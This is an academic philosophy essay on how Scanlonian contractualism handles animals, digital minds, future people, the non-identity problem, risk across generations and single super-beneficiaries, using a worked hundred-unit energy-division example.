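The choice between these options can change who gets what. Suppose two humans and a group of animals depend on the same 100 units. Principle X gives each human 50 and the animals nothing. Principle Y gives each human 45 and the animals 10. Each human needs 30 for a decent life. The animals will starve under X but will all have enough to eat under Y.

| Principle | Shares | Strongest objection if only reasoning parties count | Strongest objection if animals have trustees |
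|---|---|---|---|
| X | 50, 50, 0 | None | An animal starves |
| Y | 45, 45, 10 | A human loses 5 units | A human loses 5 units |

If only parties who can reason count, no one can reasonably reject X. Both humans do better under X than under Y, so neither has a complaint about X, and either can reject Y to avoid losing 5 units.

A human who cares about animals cannot change this result by objecting for their sake. Parfit quotes Scanlon as saying that "impersonal values are not themselves grounds for reasonable rejection", and on Scanlon's view the value of animals is impersonal. According to Elmore, Scanlon lets a person reject a principle that would prevent her from living in a way that respects animals, but not one that merely permits other people to ignore them. She may therefore give the animals 10 of her own units, making the shares 40, 50 and 10, but the other human need not contribute.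 Whether the animals starve then depends on her generosity. Suikkanen reports Brad Hooker's complaint that this protection is too indirect, because animals would matter only if they happened to matter to us.

Even so, the result means only that the humans do not wrong each other by adopting X. Letting the animals starve could still be seriously wrong in the broad sense. The humans might therefore reserve for the animals whatever the wider part of morality requires and apply the test to the rest. If it requires 10 units, they divide the remaining 90 equally, and the shares are the same as under Y. But the figure of 10 does not come from the test, and Scanlon does not say whether duties concerning animals should come before what people owe one another. *Nonhuman Animals and the Scope of Justice* notes that liberal thinkers have often accepted moral obligations directly to animals without treating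 animals' interests as a matter of justice. If justice comes first, either human could insist on 50 units, and the animals would get nothing.

If trustees can object on behalf of animals, X can reasonably be rejected. A trustee can object that an animal will starve under X, while a human under Y loses a tenth of a share that was already well above what a decent life requires. One animal's starvation is enough to reject X, so the trustee does not need to add up the suffering of the whole group. This comparison favours Y over X but does not show that 10 is the right amount. The trustee could ask for more as long as an animal's need was more serious than what a human would give up to meet it.

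The outcome also depends on what trustees may object to. Suppose the animals are replaced with simple digital minds that have pleasant experiences and stop, without pain, when the power runs out. If trustees can object only to pain, they have no objection to X, and it stands with or without them. Trustees can again reject X if they may also object to the loss of future good experiences. Limiting them to objections about pain is hard to defend, since Scanlon himself writes that some things are good for animals and that animals try to attain them.

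Elmore would widen the grounds further. A dog that looks at its lead and then at its owner is asking for a walk, and expects to get one. An owner who kicks the dog, or keeps ignoring it for no good reason, damages their relationship as well as causing distress. Elmore supports this with a test Scanlon proposed in 2017, which treats remorse as a sign that one has wronged somebody. Many owners feel remorse after shouting at a dog. Elmore attributes the lack of remorse in some owners to human-centred bias, but that explanation could be used to dismiss almost any evidence against the view.

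Elmore extends these duties to any animal capable of such relationships, because protecting dogs but not pigs would be arbitrary when people commonly think pigs are at least as intelligent. The extension matters for the long-term future, since most of the animals affected will never have an owner. But Elmore thinks the capacity for relationships explains these duties better than contractualism does, even if trustees represent the animals.

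### The utilitarian reply

Utilitarians think neither of Scanlon's options explains why cruelty to animals is wrong. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents their objection, hurting an animal unnecessarily is wrong simply because the animal suffers, and whether someone could justify the act to an imaginary trustee is irrelevant. They then argue that torturing a human is also wrong mainly because the victim suffers, and much less because the victim can reason. If they are right, people do not need a test of reasonable rejection to see why cruelty to anyone is wrong.

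Contractualists also care about suffering but explain its importance differently. Darwall, in *Contractualism, Root and Branch*, quotes Scanlon's view that a person's welfare matters morally because she could reasonably reject any form of argument that gave it no weight. A torturer hurts his human victim and also acts as if he owed her no justification, when in fact he does. No one can meaningfully justify anything to an animal, so cruelty to animals lacks this second element. On this view, cruelty to animals is a different kind of wrong, and it does not undermine the contractualist account of what people owe one another.

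That explains why humans and animals might have different kinds of claim, but it does little to help someone decide how many units the animals should get. Scanlon has acknowledged that a theory covering only part of morality risks being trivial, a worry he credits to Parfit. Animals compete with people for land and energy, which is seldom true of some of the other matters he left out, such as failing to develop one's talents.

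Using trustees fills this gap without turning contractualists into utilitarians. Suppose that under X the animals would not starve but would each have slightly poorer food. Utilitarians would add up these small losses and, with enough animals, would take the 10 units from the humans. But a trustee must speak for one animal at a time, and one animal's slightly poorer food is a weaker objection than a human's loss of 5 units.

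### Minds designed to accept their terms

So far, the digital minds have accepted only what they had reason to accept. Shulman and Bostrom ask whether people may design minds that reliably support certain rights and privileges for existing humans. They suggest that such protection could be defensible as a practical compromise, much as many societies protect minorities who are expensive to support. The case would be stronger if the digital minds endorsed the arrangement, but it may be objectionable to engineer a mind's preferences to secure its consent.

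They compare the practice with raising human children. Parents routinely teach respect for family and existing institutions, and few people object. Many more would object to parents who edited an embryo's genes to produce the same attitudes. Even if the procedure were safe and the parents wise, it would control the child's inclinations while bypassing the child's own mind and will.

Shulman and Bostrom point to two differences between digital minds and engineered children. Parents could leave a child's natural starting point alone, while programmers may have to choose some set of preferences. An engineered child might also have deeper inclinations that conflict with the engineered ones, and feel guilty or thwarted as a result. Designers might avoid this by making a digital mind more unified, or by adding a respect for human interests that interferes little with its other pursuits. Shulman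 and Bostrom do not claim that these differences settle the matter. The first is the weaker one, because having to choose some preferences does not entitle programmers to choose the ones that leave the most for themselves.

For a contractualist, terms are not made fair by the agreement of a mind built to say yes. Scanlon refused to count the acceptance of self-sacrificing parties, and a designer could now produce such parties to order. His account of promises supports the same conclusion. He holds that promises must be voluntary because of the value of having a choice, which lets people avoid the burden of a promise by not making it. He does not think consent has moral force of its own. A mind built to agree had no such chance to avoid its burden.

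Engineering a mind to consent does not change how much it loses, as the hundred-unit case shows. Suppose designers make the digital mind sincerely willing to live on 1 unit of energy, while the human takes 99. If the mind still gets welfare of 100√x from x units, its welfare is 100, compared with 707 under equal division. The human's welfare is about 99, compared with 71. The mind loses 607 units of welfare so that the human can gain about 29, whether or not it is willing. Anyone living that life would have reason to want more energy, just as a child engineered never to complain about food would still be hungry on a tenth of a normal diet. The generic objection therefore remains, even though this mind will never make it.

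But designers could change what the mind needs as well as what it accepts. Suppose 1 unit of energy gives it welfare of 100 and more energy does nothing for it. It has no welfare-based objection to receiving only 1 unit, while the human would lose about 29 under equal division. Shulman and Bostrom describe even more modest minds, including one whose only preference is that at least fourteen stars exist. Some philosophers would say that satisfying such a strange preference does nothing for anyone's well-being. Others count only preferences that a being endorses on reflection, or that come with feelings such as joy or stress. Shulman and Bostrom think designers could probably meet these conditions too, in which case a mind could have a rich life and still need very little.

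Contractualists therefore must decide how much detail to include in describing a mind's position. If they consider only what people in general want, they will give the frugal mind 50 units, 49 of which do it no good. If they include its attitude to the terms, designers can remove any objection by changing that attitude. They should include what the mind needs and how its life would go, but not whether it accepts its share.

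This would not settle every case, because needs and attitudes can be hard to separate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an Amish farmer called Jeb who lives under a flight path, wants none of the benefits of modern life, and dies when debris from a plane falls on him. Contractualists might treat his outlook as too eccentric to count, as they do with Curious, but Jeb has thought about his rejection of modern life, and dismissing it could fail to respect him as a rational agent. A digital mind that had thought carefully about its modest life could make the same complaint if others insisted it must want more.

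A mind that enjoys serving humans and wants nothing else falls between the acquiescent mind and the frugal one. It may have no use for more energy. It could still object to having no real choice, or to a principle that lets people create subordinates for their own convenience, since contractualist objections need not concern welfare. These objections are weaker if the mind can question its role and leave it, and if its designers did not interfere with its other interests. The mind would never have existed without its design, so whether it can also object to that design is part of the wider problem of people and minds who do not yet exist.

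### Doubt about whether a digital mind has interests

All of this assumes that something can be good or bad for a digital mind, which people may doubt for different reasons. Sebo (2022), in *Moral Circle Explosion*, separates conceptual questions about what moral standing is from moral questions about which features confer it and whether all beings with moral standing have it equally. Which beings have those features is an empirical question. Two people could agree about everything happening inside a computer and still disagree about whether anyone in it has a moral claim.

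Contractualists have to ask both whether a digital mind can feel and whether it can weigh reasons. Unlike an animal that feels but cannot weigh reasons, a digital mind might weigh reasons without feeling anything. Shulman and Bostrom note that on some accounts a being can have moral status without consciousness, and they think digital minds could clearly have preferences if preferences are whatever best explains goal-directed behaviour. A digital mind that reasons but does not feel seems to meet Scanlon's criterion, but it has an objection only if its life can go well or badly without experience.

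One might handle the doubt by weighting the mind's objection by the probability that the mind has interests. Suppose a human can keep all 100 units or leave 10 for the mind. On the earlier figures, giving up 10 units lowers the human's welfare from 100 to about 95, while receiving them raises the mind's welfare from 0 to about 316 if it has interests. The mind's weighted objection is therefore stronger than the human's if the probability that it has interests is above about 1.6 per cent.

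This calculation is not clearly contractualist. Discounting makes sense for a person who faces a 2 per cent risk of harm, because she exists and bears the risk. If the mind has no interests, nobody holds even a discounted objection. The method also favours extravagant claims. If the mind stood to gain a thousand times as much, a probability of about 0.0016 per cent would be enough. A contractualist could instead compare general rules for doubtful cases. A rule that gives nothing without proof would be disastrous for any mind that did have interests, while a rule that grants a modest share on reasonable evidence leaves the human about 5 worse off in this case. That comparison supports the modest share, though "reasonable evidence" still needs a definition.

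Two principles limit what can count as a reason for doubt. Shulman and Bostrom take them from a 2014 paper by Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Both apply to two beings with the same functionality and the same conscious experience:

- substrate non-discrimination: if they differ only in the material that implements them, they have the same moral status;
- ontogeny non-discrimination: if they differ only in how they came into existence, they have the same moral status.

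Neither principle implies that any digital mind is conscious. Someone who denies that silicon can support experience can still accept the principles, because on that view no silicon mind meets their condition. The principles apply most directly to a detailed emulation of a human brain, if it has the same experiences as the original. Shulman and Bostrom point out that other digital minds may differ from one another more than a human mind differs from a cat's, so treating them differently from humans need not be unfair discrimination. They add that a mind with abilities like an animal's should not therefore be treated as animals are now, because so much of that treatment is abuse.

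The ontogeny principle also bears on whether to use trustees. According to Elmore, Scanlon includes humans who will never be able to weigh reasons because they are born to humans, and he lets trustees speak for them. Elmore agrees with Talbert that this is still open to the charge of favouring one's own species. Under the ontogeny principle, a digital mind with the same abilities and experiences as one of these humans cannot have a lower status because it was not born to anyone. Anyone who accepts the principle must either allow the digital mind a trustee too or find a reason for including the human that does not depend on birth.

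## People and minds who do not yet exist

Most of those with a stake in the long-term future do not exist yet, and nothing they do can help or hurt the people who decide what to leave them. Self-interested bargainers would therefore leave them nothing, just as they would leave nothing to a digital mind that cannot resist. Many people care about their grandchildren, but that affection is unlikely to secure a share for anyone born a thousand years from now. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Rawls has a similar problem, because the parties behind his veil of ignorance still pursue their own interests.

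Contractualists avoid this problem because they can seek to justify themselves to people who are not yet alive. The encyclopedia's example is a power plant that will leak radiation in the future. The people who fall ill will have reason to reject any principle that allowed the plant, and its builders can foresee that reason. Similarly, if the present generation could use up all 100 units of energy, a later generation left with none would have a far stronger objection than present people who had to live on 50.

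### A choice that settles who will exist

A harder problem comes from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Mary can have a child in winter or in summer. She has a rare medical condition, so a child born in winter will suffer serious ailments, though its life will still be worth living. Waiting until summer would be mildly inconvenient, so she has the child in winter. Most people think she acts wrongly, but it is hard to find anyone who could object. The summer child does not exist, and it would have come from a different egg and sperm, so the winter child would never have existed if Mary had waited.

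Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. Utilitarians can say that Mary brought about less happiness than she could have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* reports that, by the 1980s, many moral philosophers thought the obvious solution was that an act can be wrong without being bad for anyone in particular. Contractualists cannot easily agree, because they require every objection to belong to an individual.

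The problem also arises for decisions that aren't about having children. A century of heavy energy use would change where people work, whom they meet and when they conceive. After a few generations, the people alive would be different people from those who would have lived under a thriftier policy. If their lives were worth living, none of them could say that the thriftier policy would have made them better off.

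Whether a digital mind can object in the ordinary way depends on what its designers are choosing. If they have settled on a design and are deciding whether to give the mind 10 units or 50, it can object to 10 because it would exist under either division. But if they choose a design prone to constant anxiety over a calmer one that would have cost slightly more, the anxious mind exists only because of that choice, so its position is like the winter child's.

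In *Contractualism, person-affecting wrongness and the non-identity problem*, Katz reports that Scanlon did not see this as a reason to leave future people out of his theory. Scanlon thought it raised a further question about when we have wronged someone, which he discussed only briefly.

### Objections that belong to a standpoint

Rahul Kumar's answer relies on the requirement that objections be generic. Anyone testing a principle compares standpoints, such as "parent" and "future child", without knowing who will occupy them. Anyone in the child's position has a strong objection to a principle that lets parents run serious risks with a future child's health to avoid a small inconvenience, while parents have only a weak objection to taking precautions. It doesn't matter to this comparison that a different child would have been born if the parents had taken precautions. *Navigating Nonidentity*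 calls this the types-of-persons approach. On this view, people wrong a future person when they treat her according to a principle that someone of her type could reject.

Katz illustrates the reasoning with a drunk driver, Abraham, who swerves along a quiet road at night and passes another driver, Bill, without hitting him. The rule against drunk driving exists for the sake of whoever might be on the road, in this case Bill. Abraham wronged Bill by putting him at risk, even though Bill was not harmed. Kumar likewise separates wronging people from making them worse off, so he can say that Mary wronged the winter child without claiming that the child would have been better off otherwise.

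Finneron-Burns (2016), in *Contractualism and the Non-Identity Problem*, also defends contractualism for future people. She argues that we owe justification to people who will exist, but not to possible people who never will. She also denies that anyone could justify creating people with lives barely worth living by saying that doing so caused them to exist. As Katz reports her argument, existence may be good for a person but need not outweigh every burden that comes with it. It is therefore plausible that a person with such a life could reasonably reject the principle that led to her creation.

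Katz accepts that contractualists can "get around" the non-identity problem in this way, but denies that they have solved it. His criticism depends on the difference between doing something wrong and wronging a particular person. In his version of the case, Wilma declines to wait two months and take an inexpensive pill, and gives birth to a blind daughter, Pebbles. If she had waited, she would have had a sighted son instead. Katz agrees that a principle against such negligence passes the test, so Wilma acted wrongly. But whether she wronged Pebbles depends on whether she can justify her act to Pebbles, who now has reasons on both sides. Pebbles is blind because Wilma did not wait, but if Wilma had waited, Pebbles would never have lived or had the music and relationships she values. She could reasonably conclude that these outweigh the blindness.

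Finneron-Burns thinks Pebbles could reasonably judge the matter either way, and that this is enough. Katz replies with a case of Parfit's in which a surgeon saves an unconscious patient's life by operating without her consent, but damages her intestines. The patient has weighty reasons to object, yet most people think the surgeon did not wrong her, because the reason for operating was weightier. Having a reason to object is therefore not enough. Contractualists also have no agreed way to weigh a burden against the existence of the person who bears it.

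Rivka Weinberg would leave existence out of the comparison, because nobody real could lack it. Katz finds this arbitrary, since Pebbles would have had no burdens either if she had never existed. Hurley and Weinberg (2015) argue more convincingly that if Pebbles is glad to be alive, this shows only that she is better off existing, and that Wilma may still have wronged her. People sometimes welcome the results of a wrong. If a traveller meets her future husband while waiting for a friend who broke a promise to collect her, the friend has still wronged her. But the analogy does not settle the matter, because the traveller already existed when her friend made the promise, whereas Pebbles had no claim on Wilma before Wilma acted.

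On another approach, causing someone to be in a bad state harms them even if they would not otherwise have been better off. *Moralischer Kontraktualismus und das Nichtidentitätsproblem* concludes that this gives contractualists at most a partial answer to the non-identity problem.

Kumar's approach works for dividing resources, because the main task there is to choose a principle, and Katz agrees that comparing standpoints can do that. If present people then break the principle, the later generation can say that their ancestors acted wrongly but may not be able to say that they themselves were wronged, which weakens any claim to resent it or demand compensation. This is a bigger problem for anyone who thinks contractualism is only about wronging particular people. On that view, as Katz points out, a parent who can foresee that any child she has will have a life worth living would do nothing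 impermissible by having the winter child.

Parfit's own solution would change the theory more, by letting people object for impartial reasons, such as concern for the well-being of whoever comes to exist. This would explain why Mary should wait, but it drops Scanlon's rule against appealing to the value of outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the resulting theory may converge with rule consequentialism, the view that the right rules are those with the best consequences.

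Kumar's approach also requires choosing the types, which is harder for digital minds because designers can decide what those minds need. The anxious mind can object if its type is "a mind with humanlike abilities", because a calmer one was available at little extra cost, but not if its type is "a mind of exactly this design", because every mind of that type is anxious. Contractualists need broad types because designers could otherwise avoid any objection by describing their product narrowly enough.

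### Whether to create a super-beneficiary

Even a broad type does not help a mind that nobody creates. The standpoint of a future child matters because some child will occupy it if Mary goes ahead. If people follow a principle against building super-beneficiaries, no super-beneficiary will ever exist to object. Finneron-Burns reaches the same result by excluding merely possible people. Contractualists therefore recognise no duty to a super-beneficiary to create it, though existing people might have their own reasons to want one to exist.

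A total utilitarian, by contrast, would count declining to create the digital mind as a large loss. In the hundred-unit case, a human living alone would have all the energy and a welfare of 100. Creating the digital mind and dividing the energy to produce the most welfare would bring the total to 1,005, so declining to create it forgoes about 905. Shulman and Bostrom note that, on many views that value creating good new lives, failing to fill the future with super-beneficiaries would be an existential catastrophe, because it would drastically reduce what the future could be worth.

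Contractualism has difficulty explaining what would be wrong with human extinction, because if humanity dies out, no future people will exist to reject a principle of ignoring the risk. People alive now can object to dying in a disaster, and that may be enough to justify some precautions. But if everyone chose not to have children and the last generation lived comfortably, a contractualist would have to find an objection in some other part of morality.

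If a principle allows people to create miserable minds, the minds created will have a very serious objection to it. Shulman and Bostrom describe views on which we have strong reasons to avoid creating minds with enormous negative welfare, even if this requires large sacrifices from existing humans, but no similar reason to create happy ones. Contractualists reach much the same position. On some of these views, happy super-beneficiaries could also make up for the suffering of others. Contractualists cannot accept this, because one mind's happiness does not answer another's complaint.

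Existing people may also have a reason to oppose creating super-beneficiaries. Shulman and Bostrom attribute such an argument to Nicholas Agar, who wrote in 2010 about "posthumans" with some combination of greater moral status, power and potential for well-being. Once such beings existed, they would have a dominant claim to scarce resources, and humans might have to give up almost everything. Agar concluded that humans have a moral reason, at least from their own point of view, not to create them.

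In the hundred-unit case, this argument is fairly strong at first. Creating the mind would lower the human's welfare from 100 to 71 under equal division, and to 10 under the utilitarian one. The mind cannot object to remaining uncreated. Only people who want to create it or would benefit from its work can object to a ban, and if none of them would lose as much from the ban as the human would from the mind's creation, nobody can reasonably reject it. But if the mind's work doubled the energy supply to 200 units, equal division would still give the human 100 units, and the human would lose nothing.

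Stating the ban as a general principle weakens the argument. Children also take a share of resources that others could have used, so a ban on creating anyone who reduces existing people's shares would rule out most births. People have strong reasons to want children, though, and one more child takes very little from any given stranger. A defensible ban would therefore have to apply only to new claimants who would impose a heavy burden on existing people, for example by leaving them without enough for a decent life.

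The argument also does not apply in the same way to a mind that already exists and wants its owner to run it a thousand times faster. That mind would lose a great deal if others refused, so people would have to compare its objection with the human's.

Agar's argument also no longer applies once the mind exists. The ontogeny principle makes a mind's origin irrelevant to its moral status, so the human cannot reduce the mind's share because nobody should have built it. The human can only complain to whoever built it. A developer's promise to support the mind from the developer's own funds might not solve the problem, because the mind could object to living on that allowance while others had far more than they needed. Anyone who wants digital minds to inherit the future thus has an incentive to create them without permission, since this would give the minds claims they would not otherwise have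 had. People therefore have good reason to settle the rules before anyone can build such minds.

Shulman and Bostrom point out a gap in one version of this argument. Someone who thinks we have duties only to existing people can object to creating super-beneficiaries who would harm people alive today, but not to creating those who would harm a later generation, because the choice would affect which humans were born. The same view would give us no moral reason to limit climate change for later generations, so Shulman and Bostrom expect most people to reject it. Contractualists who accept Kumar's standpoints avoid this problem because later humans, whoever they turn out to be, will occupy the standpoint of people who must share resources with super-beneficiaries and could object from there.

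### A small risk to each of a million minds

Present choices often affect later minds only by changing their risks. Suppose 1,000,000 digital minds will exist in a century, each with an independent 1 in 100,000 risk of losing everything it has, so that about ten will lose everything. One person alive today can remove the risk for all of them, but she would be certain to lose 1 per cent of what she has. For simplicity, everyone has the same amount to lose, and losing 1 per cent is a hundredth as bad as losing everything.

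On the ex ante reading of contractualism, people object on the basis of their prospects before the outcome is known, so each mind discounts a possible loss by its probability. A 1 in 100,000 risk of losing everything counts as a loss of 0.001 per cent. The present person's objection to paying is a thousand times stronger, so she does not have to pay.

On the ex post reading, people object based on what actually happens to them. If she does not pay, about ten minds will lose everything. Each of those losses is a hundred times worse than hers would be, so she must pay. A utilitarian would agree, but would add the ten losses together and get a ratio of 1,000 to 1.

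Scanlon adopted the ex post reading in 1998 because of cases such as a policy that forces a tiny minority, chosen at random, to undergo painful and dangerous medical experiments that benefit everyone else. In Suikkanen's version, each person has a 99.9 per cent chance of a benefit worth 100 and a 0.1 per cent chance of a loss of 1,000. The expected benefit is 98.9, so everyone seems to have reason to accept the policy beforehand. But the victims will have a very strong objection afterwards, and on the ex post reading that objection counts in full.

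Johann Frick's *Contractualism and social risk* (2015) defends the ex ante reading. Suikkanen retells Frick's case of a virus that will kill a million children unless they are given one of two vaccines. The first would save every child but leave each with a paralysed leg. The second would give each child a 99.9 per cent chance of complete recovery and a 0.1 per cent chance of death, so about 1,000 would die. The ex post reading favours the first vaccine, because death is worse than a paralysed leg. Most people would choose the second for their own child, as the ex ante reading recommends. The ex post reading also seems to rule out ordinary driving, because it will eventually kill some blameless pedestrian, and that death is worse than the inconvenience anyone else would suffer by not driving.

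Scanlon changed his mind, crediting an early version of Frick's article. In *Reply to Zofia Stemplowska* (2013), he wrote that a difficulty a critic had raised for his theory came from the way it handled risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy now lists him among the many contractualists who prefer the ex ante reading or a mixture of the ex ante and ex post readings.

Frick's example does not settle what to do about the million minds, because each child accepts a small risk of death in return for a very good chance of keeping the use of both legs. The later minds get nothing in return for their risk, since only the present person benefits if she does not pay. Sophia Reibetanz describes a closer case. A hundred workers are in a field with an unexploded mine, and only one other person, Z, can disarm it. If Z disarms it, Z will certainly get pneumonia. If Z does not, one worker will certainly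 suffer an injury ten times as bad, though nobody knows which one.

Each worker has a 1 per cent chance of that injury, and before anyone is injured, that risk counts for a tenth as much as Z's pneumonia. Z can therefore refuse on the ex ante reading, and the injured worker cannot overrule her. This seems wrong, because Z knows that somebody will suffer much more than she would. The present person is in the same position as Z, but knows that about ten minds will each suffer a hundred times as much as she would. I think the ex post reading gives the better answer in both cases.

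If that answer becomes a standing principle, the losses accumulate. Someone who gave up 1 per cent of what she had left for every such risk would have lost half of what she started with after 69 precautions, and she could object to that much more strongly than to a single 1 per cent loss.

Some contractualists combine the two readings. The encyclopedia describes two ambulance policies devised by Frances Kamm. Many people would let ambulances speed if this saved five patients for every pedestrian it killed. Far fewer would forbid a driver from braking for a pedestrian in front of her, even if the delay would kill the five patients inside. A mixed view can explain the difference by using people's prospects when nobody knows who will die, and outcomes when somebody does. But nobody can identify the ten unlucky minds in advance, so a mixed view could leave them as badly off as Reibetanz's workers.

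The ex ante reading also makes it hard to explain what anyone owes the ten minds afterwards. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that this reading cannot explain why the victims of risky but useful practices should be compensated for the harm they suffer. If each mind could object only to a tiny risk, the minds that lost everything have no stronger complaint than those that lost nothing.

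### Shared risks and longtermism

The ex post verdict depends on the risks being independent. Suppose instead that all the minds run on the same software, with a 1 in 100,000 chance that a single flaw will make them all lose everything. The average number of losers is still ten, but the actual number will be either a million or, far more probably, zero.

In *Longtermism and aggregation*, Curran (2025) argues that this changes the ex post objections. Each of the million minds might lose everything, but its objection must be discounted according to how little the precaution changes the chance of that loss. The discount is 99.999 per cent, so each objection again has the same weight as an objection to losing 0.001 per cent of everything.

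| Approach | Objection of a mind that could lose everything | Present person's objection | Must she pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ex ante, separate or shared risk | 0.001 per cent | 1 per cent | No |
| Ex post, separate risks | 100 per cent, for about ten minds | 1 per cent | Yes |
| Ex post, shared risk | 0.001 per cent | 1 per cent | No |

A utilitarian would make her pay in every case, because the expected loss is the same. *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss* defends treating such cases differently. Only actual people can supply the reasons that contractualists care about, so a standpoint that we know someone will occupy takes priority over one that perhaps no one will. If the risks are separate, it is about 99.995 per cent certain that at least one mind will lose everything, whereas if the risk is shared, it is 99.999 per cent certain that none will.

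Curran uses this argument against longtermism, the view that we should often do whatever most improves the prospects of people in the very far future, because there may be so many of them. In one of her cases, a philanthropist can save ten patients from almost certain death or fund AI safety research that would halve a one-in-a-million risk of a catastrophe killing 100 million people. The research would save 50 lives on average, but each of the 100 million has only a very weak objection to his saving the patients. Curran concludes that he must save the ten. She assumes for the sake of argument that future people have the same kinds of claim as present people, so solving the non-identity problem would not change her conclusion.

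Curran argues that allowing some objections to be added together would not help longtermists either. A passer-by must cross a road to help a choking child, even if crossing carries a tiny risk of death. She infers that tiny risks of death are too weak to count against a near-certain death, however many people face them. This argument has less force in the million-minds case, where the present person stands to lose only 1 per cent of what she has.

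The obvious worry is that the argument also counts against preventing ordinary disasters. In *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, Curran considers a volcano with a 0.05 per cent chance of killing a city of ten million. Her reasoning seems to require a government to treat one dying patient instead of protecting the city, which she admits is hard to accept. She replies that governments can justify a programme of disaster prevention as a whole, because over many sites and years it will almost certainly save someone. She doubts that this reply works for long-term catastrophes, because each effort changes the odds so little. If each risk were as small as the shared flaw, a programme would have to remove about 300,000 independent risks to have a 95 per cent chance of preventing at least one disaster.

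She acknowledges that her reply has problems. A programme with a 70 per cent chance of saving lives seems worth funding, but its beneficiaries' objections are still weaker than that of a patient who will certainly die. A useless project could also pass the test if it were bundled with a programme that was already justified. *If Contractualism, Then AMF* similarly argues that contractualists should generally favour helping very poor people alive today over protecting future people, even when protecting future people has the higher expected value.

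This does not permit present people to use up whatever they like. Curran's argument applies where present people can do little to change what happens, and she allows that contractualists could support measures that are likely to work, such as leaving money in trust. Dividing a lasting resource is often closer to leaving money in trust. If the present generation uses all 100 units, later people and minds will almost certainly have none, so their objections need little discounting. A reserve of 50 units would give them a strong claim against spending it, though that claim would weaken if the reserve was unlikely to survive until they needed it.

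## Weighing a single claimant who gains far more than others

The individualist restriction stops millions of football viewers from outweighing Jones, but it doesn't weaken a single very large complaint. In the hundred-unit case, the digital mind would lose about 288 units of welfare if it received 50 units of energy instead of 99, while the human would lose about 61 if they received 1 unit instead of 50. Someone who compared only these losses would give the mind 99 units, as a utilitarian would.

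Comparing people one at a time can even favour a super-beneficiary more than utilitarianism does. Suppose moving some energy to the mind would raise its welfare by 288 but lower the welfare of ten humans by 60 each. A utilitarian adds up the humans' losses, gets 600, and leaves the energy where it is. Someone who compares individuals weighs the mind's gain of 288 against each human's loss of 60, and moves the energy.

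In *Improving Scanlon's Contractualism*, Parfit describes a medical case with the same structure. Jack and many other people are 25 and will all die at 30. Their doctors can either let Jack live to 70 or let everyone, including Jack, live to 35. No one else stands to lose more than 5 years, so Jack has the strongest individual claim, even if there are a million others. Parfit thinks it is clearly false that the doctors should choose Jack, and he would help the others even if there were only six or seven of them.

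Parfit contrasts this with a case in which Jack will die at 30 but the others will live to 70 whatever happens. He finds it fairly plausible in that case to give Jack 40 more years instead of giving 5 more to each of twenty others. Jack could gain about as much in both cases, but he is much worse off than everyone else only in this one. Parfit concludes that Scanlon should drop the individualist restriction and give more weight to the idea that people have stronger claims the worse off they are. That idea counts against a super-beneficiary, because the digital mind is already ten times as well off as the human when they have equal shares of energy.

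Scanlon's 2025 revision helps the ten humans because the mind must now consider all ten of their reasons if it wants to reject a principle that leaves the energy with them. The revision changes nothing when a single human faces the mind, so any protection for that human has to come from how the two complaints are measured.

### A formula for complaints

Voorhoeve, in *Should Losses Count?*, examines a formal reading of contractualism called the Complaint Model, which philosophers generally credit to Parfit. On this model, a person can reasonably reject a distribution if her complaint against it is larger than anyone's complaint against the alternative. Her complaint grows with the amount she would lose and with how badly off she would be. Nobody, to Voorhoeve's knowledge, had said how to combine the two, so he proposed a formula:

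complaint against a distribution = v(her welfare under her best option) − v(her welfare under this distribution)

Here v is the moral value of a person's welfare. It always rises with welfare, but each additional unit adds less than the one before.

He illustrates the formula with a council that can either improve a park for Bob or remove a wall that blocks Ann's view of the sea. If the council improves the park, Ann's welfare is 49 and Bob's is 52. If it removes the wall, Ann's is 79 and Bob's is 48. If moral value is the square root of welfare, Ann's complaint against the park is about 1.9 and Bob's complaint against removing the wall is about 0.3, so the council should remove the wall. But if Bob's welfare would be 4 with the park and 0 without it, the same loss of 4 gives him a complaint of 2, and the council should improve the park.

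The example also shows why Scanlon wanted losses to count. Leximin, which gives absolute priority to whoever is worst off, would require the council to choose the park in both versions. In the first version, Ann would forgo a gain of 30 so that the worst-off person could have 49 instead of 48. Scanlon wanted to avoid that result without adding up everyone's welfare as a utilitarian would.

For simplicity, Voorhoeve assumes that the same people exist under both options and that nobody has a prior entitlement or deserves more than anyone else. The hundred-unit case fits these assumptions if the mind already exists and nobody owns the energy.

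### Applying the formula to the hundred units

The table compares three divisions two at a time. Each division lists the human's share first. In each comparison, the human's complaint is against the first division and the mind's is against the second. The party with the larger complaint gets the division it prefers.

| Pair | Moral value | Human's complaint | Mind's complaint | Division chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
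| 1–99 or 50–50 | Welfare itself | 60.7 | 287.9 | 1–99 |
| 1–99 or 50–50 | Square root | 5.25 | 4.95 | 50–50 |
| 1–99 or 50–50 | Logarithm | 1.96 | 0.34 | 50–50 |
| 50–50 or 82–18 | Welfare itself | 19.8 | 282.8 | 50–50 |
| 50–50 or 82–18 | Square root | 1.11 | 5.99 | 50–50 |
| 50–50 or 82–18 | Logarithm | 0.25 | 0.51 | 50–50 |
| 1–99 or 82–18 | Welfare itself | 80.6 | 570.7 | 1–99 |
| 1–99 or 82–18 | Square root | 6.35 | 10.95 | 1–99 |
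| 1–99 or 82–18 | Logarithm | 2.20 | 0.85 | 82–18 |

If complaints are plain losses of welfare, 1–99 beats both alternatives. With the square root, equal division wins, but it only narrowly beats 1–99. Making the mind more efficient enlarges its complaint and leaves the human's unchanged, so 1–99 wins once the mind is about 11.2 times as efficient as the human. At a thousand times, the mind's complaint against equal division would be 49.5, more than nine times the human's complaint against 1–99.

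With the logarithm, equal division comes out best at any level of efficiency. A logarithm measures proportional changes, and cutting the mind's energy from 99 units to 50 reduces its welfare by the same proportion whether it is ten or a million times as efficient as the human.

Comparing complaints protects the human so little here because there are only two parties, the human and the mind. Each party's complaint against one division equals what that party would gain from the other division, so siding with the larger complaint always produces the higher total of moral value. This is the utilitarian answer if moral value is just welfare, and the prioritarian answer if moral value rises more slowly than welfare. Prioritarians also maximise a total, but they count a given gain for more when it goes to someone worse off.

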